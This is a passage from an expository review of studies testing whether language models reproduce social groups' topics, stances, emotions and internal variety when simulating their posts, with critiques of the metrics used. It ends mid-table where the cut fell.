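In an example from He and colleagues, two posts both support masks, but one writer is proud and the other is grieving. The posts share a subject and a position but differ in emotion. A third post, by a grieving writer who opposes masks, would match the second in subject and emotion but not in position, so the three properties can be told apart.

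| What the writer posts | Subject | Position | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a mask shows love for the community | Masks | For | Pride |
| People died because others refused to wear masks | Masks | For | Grief |
| A child spent a year without seeing her classmates' faces | Masks | Against | Grief |

A survey would group the two supporters together, an emotion classifier would group the two grieving writers together, and a topic classifier would put all three in the same group.

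*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that language models make political discussion more ideologically polarized but emotionally calmer. After ChatGPT's release, anger fell slightly among active conservative-leaning authors relative to a comparison group.

### Sources of stress in GPT-3's posts

In *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity*, Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3 writes about the same subjects as people when describing what causes them stress. They told the model to act like, for example, a Hispanic woman who is feeling depressed, and to describe the main source of stress in her life. It wrote 3,120 blog posts, Reddit posts and conversations with a therapist. The prompts covered women and men from four racial and ethnic groups, with 390 texts for each of the eight combinations.

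Mori and colleagues compared GPT-3's posts with published results from an analysis of 2,607 written survey answers. The survey question asked respondents about the biggest source of stress in their lives and what they had done about it. *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics* (Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik, 2022) reported those results.

The model and the people were in somewhat different situations. Mori and colleagues describe the respondents as patients diagnosed with depression and psychosis, but 39 percent of the answers came from people whose questionnaire scores showed no depressive symptoms at the time. The paper's printed prompt also leaves out the question about coping. Women wrote 71 percent of the human answers, although the paper's table mistakenly attributes these to men.

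Mori and colleagues identified the subjects with a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts. Two people read each topic's most common words, named the topics, and discarded the unclear ones. The researchers then merged the remaining 23 topics into 11 broad ones.

They report that eight of the eleven topics in GPT-3's posts had a counterpart in the human answers. They counted money and unemployment separately, but these were one topic in GPT-3's posts, so seven of eleven is more accurate. The four topics without a counterpart were general stress, racism and police violence, immigration status, and the pandemic.

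### Why a similarity of 0.78 can mean almost nothing

Mori and colleagues then measured how similar the matching topics were. They looked up an embedding for each keyword in a topic, averaged the embeddings, and computed the cosine similarity between the human average and GPT-3's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, only 0.03 to 0.19 above the 0.75 for two sets of random words.

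Random words score so high because of the averaging. The embeddings of any two English words have a little in common. Averaging many of them cancels out most of what is particular to each word and leaves the common part. If two unrelated words typically have a similarity of r, the similarity between the averages of two sets of n such words is about

r / ( r + (1 − r)/n ).

With r at only 0.09 and 30 words in each set, the result is 0.75.

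The floor for this measure is 0.75, the score for random words. The table shows how far each topic's score is from that floor toward a perfect 1.

| Topic | Similarity | Position between 0.75 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.94 | 76% |
| Relationships | 0.92 | 68% |
| Work | 0.90 | 60% |
| School | 0.90 | 60% |
| Unemployment | 0.87 | 48% |
| Health | 0.85 | 40% |
| News and social media | 0.84 | 36% |
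| Family | 0.78 | 12% |

The family topic is barely closer than random words. For GPT-3's version, Mori and colleagues list the keywords "can", "stress", "deal", "lot" and "person", none of which is about families.

Even the higher scores are hard to trust. The human and GPT-3 topics on relationships have a similarity of 0.92, although GPT-3's listed keywords are everyday words such as "feel", "thing" and "make". The two topics on school have a similarity of 0.90, but the human keywords include "program" and "dissertation", while GPT-3's include "Asian", "succeed" and the stems of "expect" and "pressure". Some of the people were apparently struggling to finish a degree, whereas the model was writing about what families expect of Asian students.

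A stricter baseline would be the similarity between topics that don't match, such as the human family topic and GPT-3's finance topic. Both come from texts about stress, so their similarity could easily exceed 0.75. If it were 0.88, the scores for health, news and unemployment would be no evidence of a match. Mori and colleagues don't report any such comparison.

The measure also ignores how much a group writes about each subject. If 40 percent of the human answers but only 5 percent of GPT-3's posts were about work, the keywords for work could still match perfectly.

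### What GPT-3 added, left out and gave to the wrong group

GPT-3's extra subjects varied with the group it was writing as. Racism and police violence appeared mostly in the posts it wrote as African Americans, and more often in those written as men than as women. Immigration was typical of the posts written as Hispanic people, while perfectionism and comparing oneself with others were typical of those written as Asian people. General stress was most common in the posts written as white people.

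If a subject is missing from the human topics, the model didn't necessarily invent it. Mori and colleagues cite research that links hostile encounters with the police to depressed mood and anxiety. African Americans wrote only 221 of the 2,607 human answers. If one in twenty of those had mentioned the police, that would be only eleven answers, probably too few for a topic model to form a topic. The pandemic did come up in the human answers, though Aguirre and colleagues didn't report it as a separate topic. They list "COVID-19" and "pandemic" among the health-related words that women used more than men.

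The model's omissions are at least as important. Its posts never mentioned suicide or self-harm, which people with depression do write about. Mori and colleagues suspect that restrictions built into the model were responsible. Such omissions can't lower the similarity scores, because the scores compare only topics that appear in both collections.

The table sets the subjects that distinguished each group in the human answers beside those that distinguished it in GPT-3's posts.

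| Group | Human answers | GPT-3's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Finances, health, relationships | Health, relationships, family, news |
| Men, compared with women | Social interactions | Finances, unemployment, school, racism and police violence |
| African Americans | Community, religion | Health, racism and police violence |
| Asian Americans | Scheduling and time | Work, school, perfectionism, the pandemic |
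| Hispanic Americans | Government, bereavement, basic needs | Immigration, family, finances |
| White Americans | Family, ways of coping | General stress, news, relationships, uncertainty |

GPT-3's text matched the human text on two of the three subjects that women wrote about more. The exception was money, which worried mainly men in GPT-3's text and mainly women in the human text. Mori and colleagues also find other similarities, such as Hispanic writers worrying more about politics in GPT-3's text and more about government in the human text.

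They conclude that the model mimics some of the real distribution of stressors. But they had no human keywords for each group, so they compared two sets of findings by eye and judged for themselves what counted as agreement. The evidence for a match within any one racial group is therefore weak.

### How dissent can disappear

To measure position in free text, someone has to read each text and decide which side it takes. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) labelled comments that GPT-4 wrote in place of real users in Reddit conversations from the 2016 US presidential election. Each comment was labelled as supporting the candidate the forum was devoted to, opposing that candidate, or neutral.

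Users with a history of opposing the candidate made up 11.0 percent of those discussing Hillary Clinton and 22.3 percent of those discussing Donald Trump. GPT-4 had the users' histories as input but produced almost no comments opposing the candidate. A model can therefore stay on the right subject and take the majority's side while leaving out the views of a minority that makes up more than a fifth of the group.

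### Emotions and morals in tweets by 36 models

He and colleagues tested feeling. Their 36 models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, but the method is still useful.

They divided the tweets on COVID-19 and abortion into narrower topics, such as mask mandates or the lab-leak theory, and kept the topics with at least 1,000 tweets from each side. By their count, this left 24 topics on COVID-19 and 22 on abortion.

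He and colleagues scored moral themes as well as emotions, using moral foundations theory. The theory traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns, each with a positive and a negative side: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. For example, a tweet urging people to protect the elderly appeals to care, while one accusing a government of killing them condemns harm.

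They then averaged the match over all n topics:

S = (1/n) × Σ ( 1 − JSD(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) ).

Pᵢ is the group's set of emotion or moral shares on topic i, Qᵢ is the model's, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Comparing topic by topic catches errors that a pooled comparison would miss. If a group is angry about vaccines and hopeful about schools, and a model is hopeful about vaccines and angry about schools, the two could look identical when pooled. The drawback is that every topic counts equally, so vaccine administration, with 1.4 million tweets, has the same weight as government lockdown policy, with about 7,600.

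When comparing emotions, He and colleagues also counted each emotion's share partly towards the others, in proportion to their proximity on a psychologist's wheel that places similar emotions close together. Joy and optimism have a proximity of 0.875, joy and anger 0.5, and joy and sadness 0.

Partial credit can raise scores a great deal. If joy and anger were the only emotions, and all the group's posts were joyful and all the model's were angry, the score without partial credit would be 0. With it, the group's shares become two thirds joy and one third anger, the model's become the reverse, and the score rises to 0.71. A high score therefore doesn't show a close match unless there is something to compare it with.

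### Liberals and conservatives as a yardstick

He and colleagues compared each model's score with how closely liberals' and conservatives' tweets match each other. They reasoned that a model said to resemble liberals should resemble them at least as closely as conservatives do.

Nearly all the models failed this test for both sides. The results for moral themes were similar to those for emotions. GPT-3.5, one of the more advanced models, did worse than simpler models that had only learned to continue text.

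This standard is stricter than it sounds, because liberals and conservatives were both writing on Twitter about the same news, often in reply to other people, so their tweets have much in common apart from politics. The models wrote their tweets on request. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between spontaneous and requested tweets, and human volunteers given the same instructions might also fall short. He and colleagues don't report a ceiling, such as the match between two random halves of the liberal tweets.

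Every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives on COVID-19, but there was no significant difference on abortion. He et al. suggest that the models learned about COVID-19 mainly from social media, where liberals were more numerous, whereas people had been writing about abortion elsewhere for decades.

### Steering, optimism and missing anger

Telling a model which side to write for helped somewhat. On COVID-19, 8 of the 12 models trained to follow instructions came closer to the side named in the prompt. The effect was smaller for abortion. Models without that training wrote almost the same way whichever side the prompt named. Even when told which side to write for, nearly all the models fell short of the yardstick, and on COVID-19 they remained closer to liberals when the prompt asked for a conservative view.

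Naming either liberals or conservatives in the prompt often brought a model closer to both groups. He et al. think any political word in the prompt moved the model towards the way people discuss politics. The conservative prompt helped more than the liberal one.

In tweets about mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2 expressed much more optimism than people on either side, and much less anger and disgust. The models also appealed more to care and loyalty and condemned harm less often. The liberal prompt changed little, but the conservative prompt made the tweets more negative. This may be why it brought them closer to both human groups, which were angrier than the models.

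This also complicates the finding that the models lean liberal. If conservatives' tweets about COVID-19 were angrier than liberals', a model whose tweets were too cheerful would resemble liberals more closely even if it had no political leaning. A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether the lean disappears among model tweets that are as angry as the human ones.

He and colleagues suspect that developers train models to convey optimism because the developers worry about the risks of negative output. They also interpret the darker tone of the conservative tweets as a model bias that associates conservatives with negative emotions.

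### When the same classifier makes different mistakes

All these results depend on classifiers that make mistakes. He et al. argue that this matters little because they applied the same classifier to both collections and were interested only in the differences between them. The argument works if the classifier makes the same mistakes on human and synthetic text.

Suppose a share p of the posts in a collection are angry. The classifier detects a share d of them, and it wrongly calls a share f of the other posts angry. It then reports

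measured anger = d × p + f × (1 − p).

If d and f are the same for both collections, the measured difference equals the real difference multiplied by (d − f), so it is too small but in the right direction. If d or f differs between the collections, the measured difference can be entirely false.

| Situation | Real anger: people, model | Anger detected: people's posts, model's posts | False alarms: people's posts, model's posts | Measured anger: people, model |
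|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors on both | 40%, 20% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 10% | 34%, 22% |
| Model's anger is harder to detect | 40%, 40% | 80%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 38%, 22% |
| Model's anger is easier to detect | 45%, 33% | 60%, 95% | 10%, 2% | 32.5%, 32.7% |

Anger in a model's text could be harder to detect if the model wrote "This policy raises serious concerns" where a person would swear. The classifier would then find a 16-point gap in anger between the model and people when there was none. If the model instead expressed anger outright while people used sarcasm, the classifier would miss a real gap of 12 points.

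Some evidence suggests that classifiers err differently on machine-written text. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models each write 1,000 tweets for each of ten emotions. Emotion classifiers trained on human text did poorly on the models' text, and those trained on the models' text did poorly on human text. However, the study labeled each synthetic tweet with the emotion that the prompt had requested. If a model failed to express sadness when asked, a classifier that didn't detect sadness would be marked wrong. The prompts also banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms, which may have made the tweets unusually hard to classify.

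Errors can also differ between groups of people. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) compared classifiers' output with the moods writers had chosen for their own posts. If men wrote a larger share of the conservative tweets than of the liberal ones, for example, the yardstick based on the two sides would be slightly off.

He and colleagues have evidence that their classifiers work on human tweets. The emotion classifier averaged over 90 percent accuracy on a sample of their abortion tweets. They report no such test on synthetic tweets, and they concede that the classifiers may interpret emotion differently from the models that wrote those tweets.

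This problem has a remedy. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, show how a classifier's errors distort later statistics and test four ways of correcting them. In the simplified case above, people could label a sample of posts from each collection to find d and f, and then solve for the real share:

p = (measured anger − f) / (d − f).

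For the model whose anger was hard to detect, this gives (22 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 40 percent, which is correct. The labelled sample has to include synthetic posts, because the classifier's error rates on human posts can't be used to correct this mistake.

### Whether newer models are still too positive

Classifier errors probably don't explain all the missing anger, because later studies found the same tendency with different tools. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models to write social media posts introducing themselves as people with various disabilities. They compared 1,080 of these posts with about 1,250 Reddit posts by people who described their own disabilities. A program that scores posts by their positive and negative words rated 96 to 99.7 percent of the synthetic posts as positive, depending on the model, and 53 percent of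 the Reddit posts as negative.

A separate classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47 percent of the Reddit posts. It found none in GPT-4o mini's posts, although a sixth of the prompts had told the model to write as a person with depression.

The subjects differed as well. Words such as "pain", "surgery", "job", "money" and "unemployed" were typical of the Reddit posts, while "community", "inclusion", "journey" and "grateful" were typical of the models' text. The models wrote more about careers when the prompt didn't mention disability, so they tended to leave out work when writing as disabled people, even though real disabled people often wrote about it.

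The request for an introduction explains part of the contrast. People rarely post on a depression forum just to introduce themselves, and people writing an introduction usually try to sound friendly. The three models, which also included Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral, were about two years old when the study appeared.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people also shop. In one task, a model receives a customer's history and has to write that person's next message to customer service.

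Real customers often wrote strongly negative messages, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive. The models used more polite phrases, hedged more and avoided assigning blame. Their typical expressions included "could you" and "may I ask". Real customers wrote about refunds, fakes and broken goods, and told the staff to hurry up.

Chen, Xu and colleagues scored sentiment with another language model, which could make more errors on some texts than on others. The difference in vocabulary is harder to dismiss because it is measured directly from the words. The real gap may be even larger, since the researchers removed interactions that a program flagged as hateful or violent. The newest models in the benchmark date from late 2025, so it can't show how models from late 2026 write.

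The tendency seems to vary between models. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations between models were generally more positive than human chats. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were less positive than the rest. On one of two collections of chats, OpenAI's o3 didn't differ significantly from people. But ordinary chats contain little of the anger found in a dispute over a refund, so this test is easier than OmniBehavior's.

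A model's excess positivity can differ between groups, so subtracting the same amount from every group won't correct it. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated how strongly people from two cultural groups would express emotions that connect them with others. Every model's ratings favoured the positive emotions more than human ratings did. All but one model's ratings also favoured them more for European Americans than for the other group, whereas human ratings favoured them more for the other group.

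*Generative AI for eating disorders* (Yim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were generally more polite than people. It compared 22,359 human replies to 3,634 posts in eating-disorder forums on Reddit with four models' replies to the same posts. The models' replies were generally longer and more repetitive. This is weaker evidence about imitation than OmniBehavior provides, because the prompts asked for peer support, which could itself explain the politeness. Clinicians read 100 of the models' replies and found that, despite the polite tone, every model had produced some harmful content, such as encouragement of disordered eating.

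## Members' own words, outsiders' imitations and variety within a group

Comparing subjects and emotions shows whether a model's posts resemble a group's posts on average. A model can do well on this comparison and still write what outsiders imagine members would say, or write as if all members were alike, a fault researchers call *flattening*.

Outsiders' ideas about a group can be badly wrong. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Democrats and Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly products and guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for such products by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by 0.24. Chatbots told to represent each party gave more extreme answers than that party's real supporters.

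### Asking outsiders to answer as members

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested models for both faults. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States to cover 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as if they were members. Men, for example, wrote what they thought a woman would say.

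A researcher who had only the members' answers could see that a model's text differs from them, but not why. The outsiders' imitations can help explain the difference. If the model's text is closer to the imitations than to the members' own words, the model has probably learned how other people picture the group.

Everyone answered in free text, and the comparison used three kinds of task:

- describing what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today;
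- giving their views on two political topics, such as immigration and gun regulation, chosen because survey answers on them varied most with the identity in question;
- an annotation task, which was either to explain whether three messages were offensive or to rewrite complaints in a positive way.

Wang and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored in July and August 2023. They told each model to speak from the perspective of a particular identity, such as a Black woman living in America, and collected 100 answers per identity. Before comparing the texts, they deleted phrases that named the identity so that texts would not match just because they shared a label.

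### Nearest neighbours and average distances

Wang and colleagues compared the meaning of answers by computing an embedding for each one and taking the distance between two answers as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from each synthetic text to the closest human text, averaged over the synthetic texts. The *average pairwise distance* is the average distance over all pairs of one synthetic and one human text.

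Both can make a model whose texts vary too little look good. Suppose each text gets a score from 0 to 10 for how hard it makes a member's life sound. Five members write texts that score 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. Five outsiders, who all imagine a moderately hard life, write texts that score 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. The model's five texts score 4.8, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
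| Nearest-neighbour distance from the model's texts | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average pairwise distance from the model's texts | 3.22 | 0.62 |
| Average distance between two texts in the same collection | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Distance from each human text to the nearest model text | 3.04 | 0.44 |

The model's texts are all close to one typical member and far from the other four, yet the nearest-neighbour distance is almost zero. The average pairwise distance does not reveal the fault either. Five more members with the same spread of views would be 4.16 from the first five on average, so by this measure the model looks closer to the group than the group's own members do. The fault becomes obvious from the average distance between texts within each set, which is 0.2 for the model and 5.2 for the members.

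In this example, the model is also nearer the outsiders by average pairwise distance, but only because the outsiders' texts vary less. A lack of variety can therefore look like imitation of outsiders. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using six measures. They computed each of the two distances twice, once from embeddings and once from shared words and word pairs, and compared ratings on a five-point scale in two ways. One weakness of the ratings is that people rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models'.

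### Which groups the models misportrayed

Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for the question about life as a member and 48 for the two political topics. The table shows in how many of these the synthetic text was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' answers.

| Identity | Life as a member (of 24) | Political topics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 | 15 |
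| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | Not given | 27 |
| Women | Not given | 26 |

Chance alone would produce only about one such result in 40, although the comparisons are not independent because they use the same human answers. In one example of the fault, GPT-4 was asked to write about immigration as a person with impaired vision, and it wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

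In the annotation tasks, Wang and colleagues found no sign that the models answered like outsiders imitating a group. Answers hardly varied with identity, whether people or models gave them, so there were few group differences for a model to get wrong.

The results for the other tasks also call for some caution. Wang and colleagues checked whether members and outsiders wrote differently, and in many cases found no significant difference. The clearest differences were for Black people and Black women, and neither group appears in the table. When the two sets of human text are nearly the same, a model's text can be consistently closer to one of them, but by too little to matter.

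Some of the participants also seem to have used a language model. One of the researchers checked eight sets of answers and suspected 8 of the 100 men who were imitating women, but none of the 100 women. For non-binary people, the researcher suspected 6 outsiders and 2 members. Nobody checked the answers about White people or people with impaired vision. Wang and colleagues left the suspected answers in because they had no reliable way to filter out AI-written ones. A few such answers are enough to distort a nearest-neighbour distance. If a model's texts are typically 0.25 from the closest human-written answer but 0.10 from an AI-written one, a single AI-written answer among the outsiders could cut the distance to 0.10. AI-written answers may therefore explain part of the result for women.

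The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the 2023 models imitated outsiders for a few groups, but not that they did so for groups in general.

### Less variety than real members

The evidence for flattening is much stronger. Wang and colleagues measured variety by the average distance between a group's texts, the total variance of their embeddings, the share of unusual words and word pairs, and the number of different ratings on the five-point scale. Nearly every model's answers varied less than people's, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. The 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five ratings.

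When writing as non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty, that others ignore their pronouns. The real participants varied more. One uses both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who counts as non-binary.

Other studies have found the same tendency, though not always as strongly. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested simulated participants in studies of website design. Their open-ended answers scored 0.70 for variety in meaning, compared with 0.76 for real participants. The survey answers that Xu and Malkin suspected of being AI-written were also more alike than the rest. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup.

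### Variety within groups and differences between them

Some researchers also use "flattening" to mean the loss of differences *between* groups. Assistant models tend to exaggerate those differences. In another example from Chen and colleagues, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

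That percentage depends on variety within groups as well:

share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

If the variance is 1.5 between groups and 98.5 within them, differences between groups account for 1.5 percent of the total. In a model's text, that share could rise to 67 percent with the groups no further apart, if the variance within them fell to 0.74. A high share may therefore mean that the groups are too far apart, that their members are too alike, or both.

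*Answering the persona, not the person* separates the two by measuring both in units of the variance in human answers. It matched simulated respondents one to one with 14,000 people from a European survey. The respondents' descriptions accounted for 0.192 units of variance in the people's answers, 0.468 in GPT-5-mini's and 0.617 in Gemini's. The described traits therefore mattered two to three times as much in the models' answers as in real people's. The models also left out most of the variety among people who fit the same description. When a model answered repeatedly from one description, the variance in its answers was only 12 percent of the human variance that the descriptions leave unexplained.

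### Why models might imitate outsiders

Wang and colleagues argue that both faults come from how developers train language models on web text. They say models imitate outsiders because writers seldom state their identity. When a text does mention that someone is blind, the writer may well be sighted. A model given the label "a person with impaired vision" would then draw more on text about blind people than on text by them.

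Wang and colleagues suggest that this affects groups that outsiders discuss more than members do. They argue that White people rarely mention being White because many regard it as the norm, whereas other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not count who mentions each identity in the training text.

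Wang and colleagues' experiment with names is a better test. Names appear beside an author's text more often than labels do, so a prompt with a name should produce text closer to what members themselves write. The researchers replaced "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre" or "DeShawn Washington", and used two names each for Black women, White men and White women. The names often moved the models' answers for Black men and Black women closer to the members' own, though a gap remained. Llama 2's answers for Black men did not move closer. Names helped less with White men and White women. They also can't indicate that someone is blind or non-binary, the identities that the models misportrayed most consistently.

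If the explanation is right, training a model on text known to be written by group members should help more. Chu and colleagues trained their community models on such text, but nobody has compared the tweets those models generate with outsiders' imitations.

### Whether training on likely text causes flattening

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the *cross-entropy loss*, the score that training is designed to reduce. They argue that it rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which discourages varied answers. They expect newer models trained in the same way to keep both faults, but make no claim about other methods, such as training on a dataset that links each text to its author's identity.

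The argument about cross-entropy is mistaken as it stands. The loss rewards a model for giving each text the *right* probability, which is not the same as favouring the likeliest one. Suppose 60 percent of a group's members write that life is hard and 40 percent write that it isn't. If the model gives "hard" a probability of q, its average loss is

loss = −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂ (1 − q).

The loss is lowest, at 0.971, when q equals the real share of 0.6. Raising q to 0.9 increases the loss to 1.420, because the model then gives too little probability to what 40 percent of the members write.

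Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, develop this point. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. In the example it is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, for the members, and 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, for a model with q at 0.9. The ratio of 1.58 shows that the model's answers are too alike. They prove that the gap between the two chances can't exceed

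√ D(P‖Q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities Q from the group's P, computed with natural logarithms. In the example the gap is 0.30 and the limit is 0.56. As training brings the model's probabilities closer to the group's, the limit shrinks towards zero and the variety must become right as well.

They tested this by fine-tuning four small models on real answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was within 10 percent of 1. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. One model started with nearly the right variety, but its ratio first rose to 2.22 on one survey. The answers were multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't show how much text a model needs before its free writing becomes as varied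 as a group's.

### Where the variety goes

If cross-entropy doesn't cause the loss of variety, the most likely cause is the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this loss in Olmo 3, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers varied in meaning.

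| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from imitating example answers | Change from learning which of two answers is better | Change from rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Trained only with rewards | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came when the reasoning version was trained to imitate answers written by just two other AI models. That version lost even more variety, 78 percent, on a set of questions about contested values. Training on example answers normally uses the same cross-entropy loss function as training on web text, so the source of the examples probably matters more than the loss function. Part of the overall drop in variety is desirable because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems. Karouzos and colleagues also didn't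 ask the models to write as members of a group.

*Emulate or Estimate?* compared three models before and after assistant training. Each answered 59 questions about the economy in free text, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. For every group, the versions without assistant training came closer to the real share of people in each category. The assistants' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, measured by their word pairs, as the other versions' answers were. Hu and colleagues likewise found that models without such training did better than models trained to follow instructions on questions where people disagree more.

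The four models Wang and colleagues tested had all received further training after learning from general text, so the results can't separate the effects of the two stages. They predicted that newer models would still flatten groups, and this has largely held for assistants. But flattening doesn't seem to be an inherent result of learning to predict likely text, because a model trained on enough of a group's own answers can avoid it.

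### Making the output more random

The simplest way to try to restore variety is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Wang and colleagues had used the default of 1.0 and also tried 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4. At 1.4, its sentences broke down into nonsense. The share of unusual words and word pairs reached the human level only at that setting, because the nonsense contained so many unusual words. The answers still varied less than people's on the other three measures. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the assistants kept repeating themselves even at a temperature of 1.5.

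Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest why. After assistant training, Olmo 3's answers used at least as wide a range of words as before, but their meanings became more alike. Choosing words more randomly doesn't restore opinions that the model now gives almost no probability.

Some researchers want varied reactions, for example to anticipate how people might misuse an app, but don't need them to match a particular group. Wang and colleagues found that invented biographies with details such as a pet's name or a favourite meal usually produced more varied answers than demographic labels. Using biographies also avoids treating race or gender as what determines a person's thinking. Given the label "Black woman", GPT-4 opened some answers with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey".

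### Stereotyped words in self-descriptions

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, examined how prompt wording affects such stereotypes. Five newer open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups, each combining one of five racial or ethnic categories with one of three genders. The prompts gave the identity as a label, a form-like entry or a surname with a title, such as "Ms. Garcia". They also either told the model to be the person, asked it to think of such a person, or presented the identity as earlier answers in an interview.

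To find stereotypes, Lutz and colleagues looked for *marked words*, which occur significantly more often in texts for one group than in texts for a reference group (here, White people or men). They excluded words repeated from the prompt. These are some of the words they found.

| Persona | Marked words |
|---|---|
| Black woman | strength, resilience, ancestors |
| Hispanic man | proud, family, salsa |
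| Middle Eastern man | hospitality, faith, muslim |
| White man | outdoor, stubble, beer |
| White non-binary person | gender, pronouns, androgynous |

Texts for non-binary people had the most marked words and the least variety in meaning, while texts for men were among the most varied. Texts for Hispanic and Middle Eastern people also did poorly. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic people weren't, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other ethnic groups.

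Names and the interview format reduced the number of marked words in all five models. They also increased variety in most of the models, but not consistently in Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, which had the worst results overall. OLMo-2-7B, one of the smallest models, had the best results. Both changes had side effects. Lutz and colleagues chose the surname Jeanbaptiste for Black Americans, but one model treated it as the name of a history enthusiast in Paris. With some interview prompts, Gemma-3-27B always refused or answered as an AI instead of playing the role. Lutz and colleagues left such texts out of their analysis.

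Lutz and colleagues had no self-descriptions by real people to compare with the generated ones. They assumed that a person's race or gender should make no difference to a self-description, since there is little evidence that these traits alone distinguish real self-descriptions. But if Hispanic women do mention their heritage more often than White men, a model that never mentions it would use fewer marked words but be less accurate. The study shows which prompts reduce stereotyped wording, but not which ones make a model write more like the group.

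Members may dislike an imitation even when it copies real features of their speech. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) describes an earlier study of chatbots that wrote in African American English or queer slang. Speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that used Standard American English, and participants from both groups called the imitations "unnatural" and "a mockery".

### More detailed personas and role-play training

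One way to try to increase variety is to give a model more detailed descriptions of more people. For *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 1,144 people with 26 attributes each, including age, politics, hobbies and appearance. They had eight models take a personality test, judge moral scenarios and write introductions as these people.

The answers of 2,058 real people to the personality test were as varied as if they had used 3.69 of the five options equally often. For seven of the models, the equivalent figure was between 1.36 and 3.58. Increasing the number of invented people from 50 to 1,100 brought the models little closer to the range of human answers. The models that followed the descriptions most faithfully also produced the most extreme populations. In those models, invented people described as high in a trait differed from those described as low by more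 than six standard deviations, whereas real social groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. Six standard deviations is far too much, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because real people chosen for high and low scores would also differ by more than ordinary groups do.

Training a model for role-play didn't reliably help. A version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on literary characters chose the middle option for 83.7 percent of its answers to the personality test, and the equivalent number of options it used fell from 3.36 to 1.36. But on the moral scenarios that number rose from 2.99 to 4.27, and by one measure the model's written introductions also became more varied. Xiao and colleagues had no human introductions for comparison, so they couldn't show whether this made the model's introductions more like real ones. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned on answers from the population they wanted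 to match, which fictional characters don't represent, and got more consistent results.

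## A group's usual tone and its reaction to a particular event

Fine-tuning on a population's answers can give a model the right overall mix of answers, but the model may still get the group's reaction to a particular event wrong. For example, a model that writes sarcastic posts as often as a forum's members do, but about different things, is of little use for predicting how the forum will react to tomorrow's news.

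### The right mix with every prediction wrong

Suppose a group reacts badly to five of ten events, and a model predicts bad reactions to the other five.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
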